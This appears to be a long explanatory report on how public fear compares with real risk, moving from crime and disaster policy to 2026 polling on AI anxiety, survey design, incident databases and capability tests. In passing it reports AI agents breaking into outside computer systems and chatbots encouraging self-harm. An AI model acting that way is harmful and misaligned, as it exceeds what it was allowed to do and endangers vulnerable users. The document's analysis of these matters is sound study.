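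Tuffin and colleagues concluded that police could not change public perceptions just by being visible and familiar. Two of the six areas showed no improvement on the main measures, and residents saw less trouble from young people in the areas where police had analysed that problem closely and involved local people in solving it. These comparisons between individual areas rest on small numbers. The programme's organisers also did not choose the trial areas at random, and the government's own researchers evaluated the results, though with outside advisers and reviewers.

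Ministers then promised neighbourhood policing for the whole country. Yet in December 2009 the Home Office (2009), the ministry responsible for the police, wrote that crime had fallen considerably over ten years while the public still believed it was rising. People may judge crime on their own street by what they see and national crime by what they hear. If so, better local policing would do little to change their beliefs about national crime.

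Feelings of security can nevertheless improve across a whole country. Statistics Netherlands' *People feel less unsafe* (2012) reports that the share of Dutch residents who occasionally felt unsafe fell from one in three in 2005 to one in four in 2011. Most of the decline came before 2008, and its cause is unclear. The share of people who had been victims of common crime hardly changed from 2010 to 2011.

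Tim Verlaan's thesis *Blue on the street* (2025), published by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, argues that following up reports of crime quickly and consistently may be a more promising way for police to win trust than more visible patrols. Victims who hear back from a detective learn something about how well the police work that they would not learn from seeing a patrol car pass.

### Tryghed as a political aim in Denmark

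Danish politicians have gone further than the British in making the feeling of safety an aim of policy. The Danish word for it, *tryghed*, also suggests warmth and being looked after. nordics.info's *The age of insecurity and the Danish welfare state* describes how surveillance cameras came to be called "tryghed cameras" and the police put up 300 more. New local police stations opened in small towns where people feared crime, rather than in the places with the most crime. An early retirement scheme and help with inflation were also meant to make people feel secure, and the 2022 general election became known as the "tryghed election".

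In a long-running Danish survey, the share of people who said they generally felt insecure in their everyday lives rose from 2.5% in 2004 to one in five in 2021. The Carlsberg Foundation, which funds research on the subject, notes in *POLSAFE* (2025) that many people still feel unsafe even though crime has been declining for 30 years. This suggests that crime was not the main cause of the rise in insecurity. The rise does not prove that tryghed (security) policies failed, since politicians may have adopted them because voters were already uneasy.

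Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark found support for this in a 2020 survey of 20 rich countries. People who worried about one thing, such as illness, tended to worry about others, such as losing their job or becoming a victim of crime. After allowing for other differences, the researchers found no less worry about crime in countries that spent more on police, prisons and courts. People felt less insecure in countries with more generous pensions, sickness benefits and retraining, but more insecure in countries that spent more on some other kinds of welfare. If fear of crime is partly a fear about money and the future, spending more on police is a poor way to reduce it.

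If a town with little crime gets a police station because its residents are afraid, a district with more crime goes without those officers, and politicians may give its residents' fears less attention. nordics.info reports that poorer Danes feel much less secure than richer ones, and that some vulnerable people feel less safe because of the tougher measures the state applies in their areas. However, people in small towns also pay for the police, and a distant station can mean a long wait for help. How well the stations work is still unclear. The Carlsberg project, led by Jesper Asring Hansen of Aalborg University, aims to compare how feelings of safety and trust change when stations open or close, for both majority and minority citizens.

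A newer survey method may help connect fear with particular dangers. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Danish Policy on Public perception of safety* describes surveys that ask people to name and locate an incident that made them afraid. For example, if several people say that someone followed them in the same badly lit underpass, police can do more about that than about a finding that a fifth of the population feels insecure.

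### Fearful countries and dangerous countries

Levels of fear also differ widely between countries, and danger explains only a small part of the difference. Treisman (2011), in *The Geography of Fear*, compared answers from six surveys, three of them polls of European Union countries, about dangers ranging from nuclear war to medical errors. People in Portugal were two to three times as likely as people in the Netherlands to say they were afraid. The spread of weapons of mass destruction, genetically modified food, and new viruses each worried more than 80% of Greeks but fewer than half of Finns.

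A world war would threaten the Dutch about as much as the Portuguese, so differences in exposure can hardly explain the gap on that question. For some other dangers, Treisman compared fear with actual rates of harm and found that the two often had little connection. In 2009, people tended to be less afraid of swine flu in countries where more people had caught it, but that could also be because frightened people took more precautions or because some countries counted infections better than others.

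Treisman found more reported fear in countries whose cultures most discourage showing emotion, so differences in willingness to admit fear do not seem to explain why some countries report more of it. About two-thirds of the variation in fear within Europe is associated with pessimism, by which he means overestimating how likely disasters are. This does not show which comes first, because frightened people also become more pessimistic. Fear was also more common in countries where more people believe in Hell and fewer believe in Heaven, but he had data for only 15 to 25 countries and offers religion as a conjecture.

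The same people tended to be afraid of many unrelated things, much as the Danish researchers found. High worry about one danger may therefore depend more on the person or the country than on the danger. The dispositions Treisman describes probably change slowly, however, so they are a poor explanation for a sharp change within one country, such as the Danish rise after 2004.

### Disaster spending and votes

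Disasters offer the best evidence on whether voters reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra combined each county's results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending there and of damage from storms, floods and other disasters. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national changes from one election to the next.

When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Each extra vote took an estimated $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Government spending matched these electoral rewards, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

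Visibility alone apparently does not explain why voters reward disaster relief more than preparedness. When Healy and Malhotra separated money paid to individuals from relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes, even though residents can see a crew clearing their street. Large preparedness projects did no better than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, though, so they could not test whether voters had heard about any of this work.

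They estimate that a dollar of preparedness is worth about $15 in damage avoided. The calculation starts from their finding that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million:

damage avoided = 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million

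extra spending = 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

Dividing the first figure by the second gives $7.37 saved per dollar in a single cycle. The benefits continue in later cycles, but they shrink as flood walls and other projects wear out, and a dollar saved later is worth less than a dollar today. With 4% interest and 6% wear a year, the value of the benefit falls by a factor of about 1.48 each cycle. Adding up all the future cycles gives 7.37/0.48, or about $15 per dollar.

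The arithmetic behind the $15 estimate is right, but the statistical margin of error on the 0.105% alone allows for anything from about $3 to more than $25. The estimate is probably also too high, because the calculation applies that percentage to damage in the whole country. Only about a third of counties received any preparedness money in a typical cycle, and a 1% increase has no effect where there was no funding to begin with. The paper notes that the estimate is also an average, so if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next dollar would save less. Preparedness very likely paid for itself, but the $15 figure is not reliable enough for planning a budget.

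The finding about voters is also open to dispute. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that voters are more interested in funding preparedness than earlier research suggested, and that legislators tend to underestimate this interest. Both findings could be true, because people who support preparedness when surveyed about it may not remember it when they judge everything a president has done at an election. Neither kind of study measures fear directly. For example, a family that votes for the president after receiving a relief payment may be grateful but feel no safer from the next flood.

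### Applying the evidence to AI

Everyday harms from AI, such as voice-cloning fraud, are like crime in that they recur and can be counted. A government could test an anti-fraud programme much as Tuffin and colleagues tested reassurance policing. It would choose pairs of similar towns, run the programme in one town of each pair, and measure losses and fear in both towns before and after. It would need the comparison towns because worry might fall everywhere for unrelated reasons.

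Treisman's results suggest that differences between countries in polls on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to worry. Greeks worried more than Finns about food and viruses, so if they also worried more about AI, that would not show that AI was more dangerous in Greece, or even that Greeks particularly disliked it. Asking the same people about a few unrelated dangers would help to separate a fear of AI from this general tendency.

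The evidence on guards and patrols is a weaker guide to AI. A warning label on a chatbot might alarm people who had never thought of the chatbot as risky and reassure those who had, as the police officer did in the students' photographs. But an officer can step in if something happens, whereas people who see a label must still protect themselves, so the comparison only suggests a hypothesis to test.

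Research on terrorism judges public fear mainly against counts of deaths, but AI has caused no catastrophe whose deaths could be counted. Mueller and Stewart used such counts to call the fear of terrorism excessive, and even their estimate depends heavily on one day. They put an American's risk of dying in a terrorist attack at about one in 4 million a year over the half-century that includes the 2001 attacks, more than ten times the figure for the years since. An analyst who had used only the decades before 2001 would have badly underestimated what terrorists could do.

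Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because thousands of counties had suffered floods and storms, some with more protection than others. No such comparison exists for a disaster that would happen once and affect every country. Claims that the public worries too much or too little about an AI catastrophe have to be checked against tests of what AI systems can do and the judgement of experts. Both could be wrong in ways that no past record would reveal.

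## How surveys measure public anxiety about AI

American polls from 2026 asked about different things, so their results are compatible even though some suggest fear of AI and others near indifference. A third of adults saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, and about half were more concerned than excited about it, but only 6% of registered voters ranked it among their two most important issues.

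### What the questions ask about

Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. This is probably the best long-running measure of how secure people in the United States feel about AI. However, it measures the balance between the two feelings, not their strength, so someone who is very excited and very concerned gives the same answer as someone who is slightly both.

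Chapman University asks Americans what they fear, and in April 2026 it included specific questions about AI for the first time. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report on the results, reports that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, and 49.7% that it would harm the economy. About as many (51.8%) feared that someone they loved would become seriously ill, while more feared corrupt government officials (61.1%) and a world war (58%). Because the same 1,221 people answered all these questions, researchers can compare their fear of AI with their general tendency to worry.

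Other questions measure perceived risk. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll that ABC, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos ran in October. Of those surveyed, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. A retired person may expect AI to eliminate many jobs without feeling anxious about it. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports responses to a more personal question in June, when 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. In Pew's survey the same month, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years.

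When people are asked whether AI is good or bad, they make an overall judgment of its benefits against its harms. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. A person could think AI carries a serious risk and still call it good because of what it might do for medicine. In March, NBC News asked registered voters whether the benefits outweighed the costs. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 34% thought so and 57% thought the opposite.

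Trust is a judgement of people and institutions, not an estimate of danger, though distrust may make people feel less safe. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes a question from May about whether government policy would ensure appropriate use. In the detailed results, 47% answered "probably will not" and 20% "certainly will not" (CBS News, 2026). CBS also asked what AI companies were trying to do, and 78% said the companies wanted to replace human workers, while 71% said they wanted to make scientific and medical advances.

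Pollsters also ask what people want done. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. People can support safety rules without being afraid. Most would support fire inspections for hotels, for example, though few are afraid to stay in one. Answers like this are therefore easy to mistake for fear.

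### Anxiety scales

Psychologists measure a person's anxiety with scales, which combine answers to many statements into a score, because a single question is a crude measure. Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang, researchers in Taiwan, published the widely used AI Anxiety Scale in 2019. It has 21 statements in four groups, and respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

| Group | What the statements say makes the person anxious or afraid |
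|---|---|
| Learning (8 statements) | Learning all the special functions of an AI product; learning to use AI products; learning particular functions; learning how a product works; learning to interact with it; taking a class on AI development; reading a manual; failing to keep up with advances |
| Job replacement (6) | AI making people dependent; making them lazier; replacing humans; humanoid robots taking jobs; becoming dependent on AI and losing some of one's own reasoning skills; AI replacing someone's job |
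| Sociotechnical blindness (4) | Misuse of AI; various problems associated with it; AI malfunctioning and getting out of control; AI leading to autonomous robots |
| AI configuration (3) | Finding humanoid AI scary; finding it intimidating; being scared of it without knowing why |

"Sociotechnical blindness," the name for a group of fears, comes from an earlier argument that people become anxious about AI when they forget the humans who design and run it.

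Researchers build such a scale by defining the feeling they want to measure, writing more statements than they need, and asking specialists whether anything is missing. They then give the statements to a sample of people (301 in this case) and use factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They drop statements that fit no group.

The next step is to check reliability, which means how consistent the answers are. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has k statements with similar variances, and the average correlation between them is r, then approximately

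α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose the average correlation between statements is 0.4. A scale with three statements has an alpha of 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, and one with 21 statements has an alpha of 8.4/9, or 0.93. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum, so the long scale passes and the short one fails, although the statements in both are equally closely related. A high alpha means that random slips in answering have little effect on the score, but the statements may still leave out some of what people fear.

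Researchers validate a scale by checking whether it measures what they intended. Wang and Wang tested whether the groups of items in their scale were distinct and whether scores were related to people's motivation to learn. None of these checks involves the danger AI poses, so a scale could measure anxiety very well even if the thing people feared were harmless.

The AI Anxiety Scale hardly covers catastrophic risk. The statements about loss of control and autonomous robots come closest, but neither mentions mass deaths or extinction, and eight of the 21 statements are about learning. A programmer who is terrified of losing control of AI might give a 7 to the four statements on sociotechnical blindness, a 4 to those on jobs and a 1 to everything else, for a total of 63 out of 147. A man who hates learning new software but has no other strong views on AI might give a 7 to the learning statements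 and a 4 to the rest, for a total of 108. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the four groups of statements separately, but the scale still has no statement specifically about the programmer's main fear.

Some other instruments do mention catastrophe. A five-item scale that Cornelia Sindermann and her colleagues published in 2021 includes the statement that AI will destroy humankind, although agreeing with it indicates perceived risk more than anxiety. In 2020, Jian Li and Jin-Song Huang proposed eight types of AI anxiety, one of which concerns existential risk.

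### Trends since 2018

Public opinion on AI was already mixed before chatbots became popular. For their 2019 report, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. They asked how good or bad the effect would be if machines could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical human. About a third of respondents expected the effect to be bad on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. About a quarter expected it to be good.

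Pew's series on concern and excitement began in 2021. The last two columns show the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Republicans more concerned | Democrats more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 45% | 31% |
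| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 49% | 56% |

Almost all of the national increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, but the new wording can't explain the rise because the figure barely moved when Pew introduced it in 2022.

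Since 2023 the share who are more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%, while AI systems have become far more capable. People may have made up their minds early. The question may also miss growing concern, because someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is badly frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

Other repeated surveys have found larger changes. Gallup (2026), which runs an annual survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% said in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March 2026.

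That three-point rise came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, but it may well be due to chance. The September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which is larger than the rise. The answers on speed changed even less. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of adults thought in February that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a figure of 64% for a similar question, which AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, put to a different panel in late September.

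### The parties change places

The national figure stayed flat because concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans. In 2023, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2026, Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to feel that way.

Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of this. Pew Research Center reports that concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats over those three years and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It didn't change significantly among moderates in either party. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share changed little, from 70% to 68%.

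Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that Democrats and Republicans had switched places on confidence in AI, although overall confidence barely changed. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

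Republicans and Democrats are exposed to the same AI systems, so the danger is unlikely to have fallen for one group and risen for the other. Many people probably adopt the views of politicians they support, and President Trump backs fast development. A Democrat could also reasonably expect more harm from the same technology if she thinks an administration she distrusts won't restrain AI companies. The polls can't separate these explanations, but under either one the parties might switch positions again after a change of president, regardless of what happened to AI.

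Democrats and Republicans differ much less on some questions. AP-NORC found that similar shares of each party wanted the government to treat human control of AI as a high priority, and in the Rutgers survey 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Party therefore seems to affect people's stated worry more than their support for safeguards.

### How wording changes the fear of extinction

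On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the ABC poll, conducted between 9 and 13 October, 33% of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The 40-point difference does not show that public worry fell, because being concerned about a possible threat is different from believing the risk is high.

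Most of the 40-point gap between the Quinnipiac and ABC figures comes from how many answer choices each one includes. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. ABC's 33% includes only people who chose "high risk", not those who saw a smaller risk. Comparing only the strongest answer in each poll, 38% with 33%, reduces the gap to 5 points.

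A third poll, which *Politico* commissioned from the research firm Public First in mid-September, gives the same impression. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

| Poll | Subject | Strong answers only | With milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
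| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 37% (almost certain or significant) | 63% (adding moderate) |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Concern about a threat to human survival | 38% (very concerned) | 73% (adding somewhat) |
| ABC, 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction | 33% (high risk) | Not in ABC's report |

About a third of Americans give a strong answer, and roughly two-thirds give at least a mild one. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) is an older report consistent with this. It found that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation, a statement that people can agree with even if they think the chance is small.

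The remaining five-point difference between the Quinnipiac and ABC polls has several possible causes. People can reasonably be very concerned about an outcome they think unlikely if it would kill everyone. A threat to human survival is also less extreme than extinction, because humanity could survive the threat. ABC asked about extinction along with jobs, hacking and inequality, which may have made extinction seem remote by comparison. The two polls also questioned different people, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

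None of these polls asked for a probability. One person may call a 5% chance of extinction high because the stakes are so great, while another may use the word only for chances above 50%. The polls therefore don't show whether the 33% rate the risk higher than experts do.

Making respondents choose between two concerns also changes the results, evidently because many people have both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, only 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity, while 52% chose humans using AI to do harm.

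The answer options also affect measured support for AI policies. The *Politico* poll offered a choice between pausing AI development and letting it continue, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who chose a pause in the *Politico* poll probably wanted less than a full stop, but they had no option for that.

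### Believing in extinction but ranking it low

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues, and for AI it was very low in the spring of 2026. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by *The Argument*, an American magazine, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

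A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who thought it was likely and did rank AI as a top issue. So about one in 14 of the voters who expected extinction called AI a top issue, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else (4% of all voters). Rounding could change these ratios a good deal, but people who thought AI would probably end humanity were apparently not much more likely than others to call it a top issue.

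Voters may not care, but they may also think the danger is decades away or that no politician can do anything about it. A question that allows only two issues also pushes out anything less pressing than the cost of living. Some voters may say "likely" to a pollster without having thought about it much. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. He compares this to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

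The poll took place in late May and early June, before the summer's incidents. By September, 69% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. This shows people were paying attention, but they can follow a story and still vote on other issues. Worry about terrorism was also high after 2002, while the issue's salience was low.

### Good for me, bad for society

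In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 50% said it was good for them personally, so at least 7% of respondents must have said both, and the true share is probably much higher. The two answers are compatible. For example, an accountant who saves an hour a day with a chatbot can believe it will put other people out of work. People may also judge AI in their own lives by experience and AI in society by the news, as they may with crime.

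The headline finding that half of Americans think AI is good for them depends on the answer choices. In February, Pew asked about AI's effects over the next 20 years and let people answer that they would be equally positive and negative, or that they weren't sure.

| | Bad or negative | Good or positive | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society, ABC | 57% | 42% | Not reported | Not reported |
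| Society, Pew | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| Self, ABC | 49% | 50% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Self, Pew | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |

When a middle answer was available, 23% of people expected AI to be good for them. The gap between views of AI's effect on society and on oneself varies much less between polls. The share calling AI bad for society was 8 points higher than the share calling it bad for themselves in the ABC poll, and 9 points higher in Pew's.

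The table also suggests that people without a firm view may lean slightly towards AI when pushed to choose. The share answering "bad for society" was 17 points higher in ABC's poll than in Pew's, and the share answering "good" was 26 points higher. This comparison assumes that opinion was the same in both polls, but it may have changed between February and October, and people may judge AI's present effect differently from its effect over 20 years.

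Quinnipiac's question on personal effects drew gloomier answers than either, with 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expecting the reverse. The phrase "good for me" leads people to think of what they get from AI, while "harm" may bring to mind scams and lost privacy.

### People who aren't sure

The share of Americans who are undecided about AI also depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 1% of respondents gave no answer to the question on concern and excitement, which had no "not sure" option, while 14% chose "not sure" on the question about jobs, which did. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, half of the respondents were unsure whether AI's effect on society was positive or negative, or didn't answer.

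Leaving out people who took no side changes the result a great deal. In that poll, 39% of respondents called the effect negative, but they made up 78% of those who took a side. A newspaper could report either figure, though 39% is the better guide to how many Americans hold the view.

Most people don't know AI well, so uncertainty about it is sensible. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, people got 48% right on average, which is about what they would get by guessing. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but they got only 49% right. Knowing how a system works is different from knowing how dangerous it is, and people can have good reasons to fear what they don't understand. Still, many opinions about the risks of AI, including those of people who feel safe, probably rest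 on little technical knowledge.

### Who answers

Pollsters need a sample that resembles the whole population, but people who rarely go online are difficult to reach in an online survey, and their views of AI may differ from everyone else's. Pew used to give tablets and data plans to panel members without home internet, and now interviews some people by telephone. Other pollsters recruit people who have volunteered to take surveys online, who may be more comfortable with technology than most people.

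In Chapman's survey, 46% of people who used AI at least once a week feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. A sample with too many users would therefore make the country look less afraid than it is. People who were less afraid may have been more willing to try AI, so the difference doesn't show that using it calms people.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is selected. For a simple random sample of n people, it is about 0.98/√n for a share near 50%, which gives 2.1 points for AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents. AP-NORC reports 2.9 points because pollsters give extra weight to groups that are under-represented in the sample, which makes the result less precise. Its poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,100 people.

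A survey question can also go to only part of the sample. In the poll covered by *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an ABC report reprinted by The Pulse of NH, several questions went to only half of the 2,545 people, which raised the margin of error from 2 points to 2.8. Margins for a single party or age group are larger still.

### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries its question on concern and excitement. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, and a median of 42% felt both equally. People in the United States and Italy were the most concerned, at about 50%, and people in South Korea were the least, at 16%.

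The Ipsos AI Monitor instead asks people separately whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and whether they make them excited, so people can agree with both. On average across 32 countries in 2024, 50% were nervous and 53% were excited. On Pew's question, many of these people would have had to choose one emotion or a middle option.

The World Risk Poll, which Gallup runs for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, covers many poorer countries that other surveys leave out. In 2021 Gallup asked people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said mostly help and 28% said mostly harm. For older hazards, such as severe weather and unsafe food, Gallup asks people both how worried they are and whether they or someone they know has recently suffered serious harm. If it asked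 both questions about AI fraud, researchers could directly compare fear with experience.

The British government's tracker survey on data and AI includes an open question asking for one word to describe how people feel about AI. In 2023, "scary", "worry" and "unsure" were among the most common answers. The open question lets people name their own feelings, but the answers are hard to compare from one year to the next, and a single word doesn't show what the person is scared of.

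Some of these differences may reflect the general tendency to worry that Treisman found. Countries also differ in which AI products people use and what politicians say about them, and translators may not find an equally strong word for "concerned" in every language. Changes in a country's answers to the same question over time are therefore better evidence than its place in an international ranking.

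## How AI risk is measured, and how public views compare

Whether Americans worry too much about AI depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which no single number can measure. Counts of past harm depend heavily on what journalists report. Tests show what AI systems can do, but mostly in artificial conditions. Experts disagree widely about disasters that have never happened.

### Incident records

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning fraudster, that is a near harm. A chatbot's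 wrong answer usually doesn't count if nobody relied on it.

Editors of the AI Incident Database file every article about an event under one incident number, so heavy coverage of a single event doesn't inflate the count. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). But the editors record public allegations and don't check every claim themselves. High-level definitions of an incident also leave many details to the people who apply them, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

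The database has been growing faster. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) lists incidents 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025. Atherton's February 2026 roundup gives the total for November to January, and the August 2026 roundup gives the total for May to July. The gap in incident numbers between those two roundups gives the figure for February to April.

| Period | Incidents added |
|---|---|
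| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |

Editors may add an incident months after it happened, so these figures don't measure how many incidents occurred in each period. In October the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the database contained more than 260 incidents so far that year. Editors had added 257 from February to July alone, so the newspaper's figure probably covers only incidents that occurred in 2026, and it will rise as editors add more of them.

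Even with correct dates, a rising count would not show that AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts mix three things, which one can write as

reported incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as the number of conversations people have with chatbots. Suppose use doubles, harm per use falls by a quarter, and the share of harms that reach the news doubles. The number of reported harms then triples (2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3), even though each use has become safer.

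The share of incidents that reaches the news is the hardest part to estimate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases. More public attention to AI increases reporting, but each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Databases built from news also miss unreported incidents and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that news favours sudden and alarming events. Journalists rarely have an event to report when a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot.

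Journalists tend to cover what alarms people, so a count based on news reports partly reflects the public fear it is supposed to test.

Different catalogues also give very different totals. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists about 18,935 incidents and hazards (dangers that have not yet caused harm). That is more than ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database has, but Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in the OECD monitor. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share reflects what journalists cover rather than how much people use AI.

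Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure in conversations where American users raise suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers combined this figure with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots, and estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then estimated how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, using OpenAI's figures on how its models respond.

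| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of incidents rose sixfold. The estimated number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds, but their rate fell by almost half, so a person worried about the total and a developer who claims that chatbots have become safer could both be right.

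The estimates are rough, however, because they apply one company's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with them. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, they gave a 59% chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that harm per conversation had risen too. In the remaining 32% of cases, the trend was too unclear to classify.

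The same method could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers don't disclose how often they try. For voice-clone fraud, it worked only with a weak measure of exposure. Incident records can show that a kind of harm has happened and give a rough minimum for how often, but they can seldom show whether it is becoming more likely.

### Tests of what AI systems can do

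Testers can look for dangers before anyone is hurt. METR, a non-profit research organisation, summarises a model's ability in a single figure called its time horizon. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

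p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A 12-hour horizon means the model completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours. It doesn't mean the model works for 12 hours, and it is a poor guide to reliability. For illustration, if b were 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

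In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A later change to METR's analysis lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and at least one model has already reached that limit.

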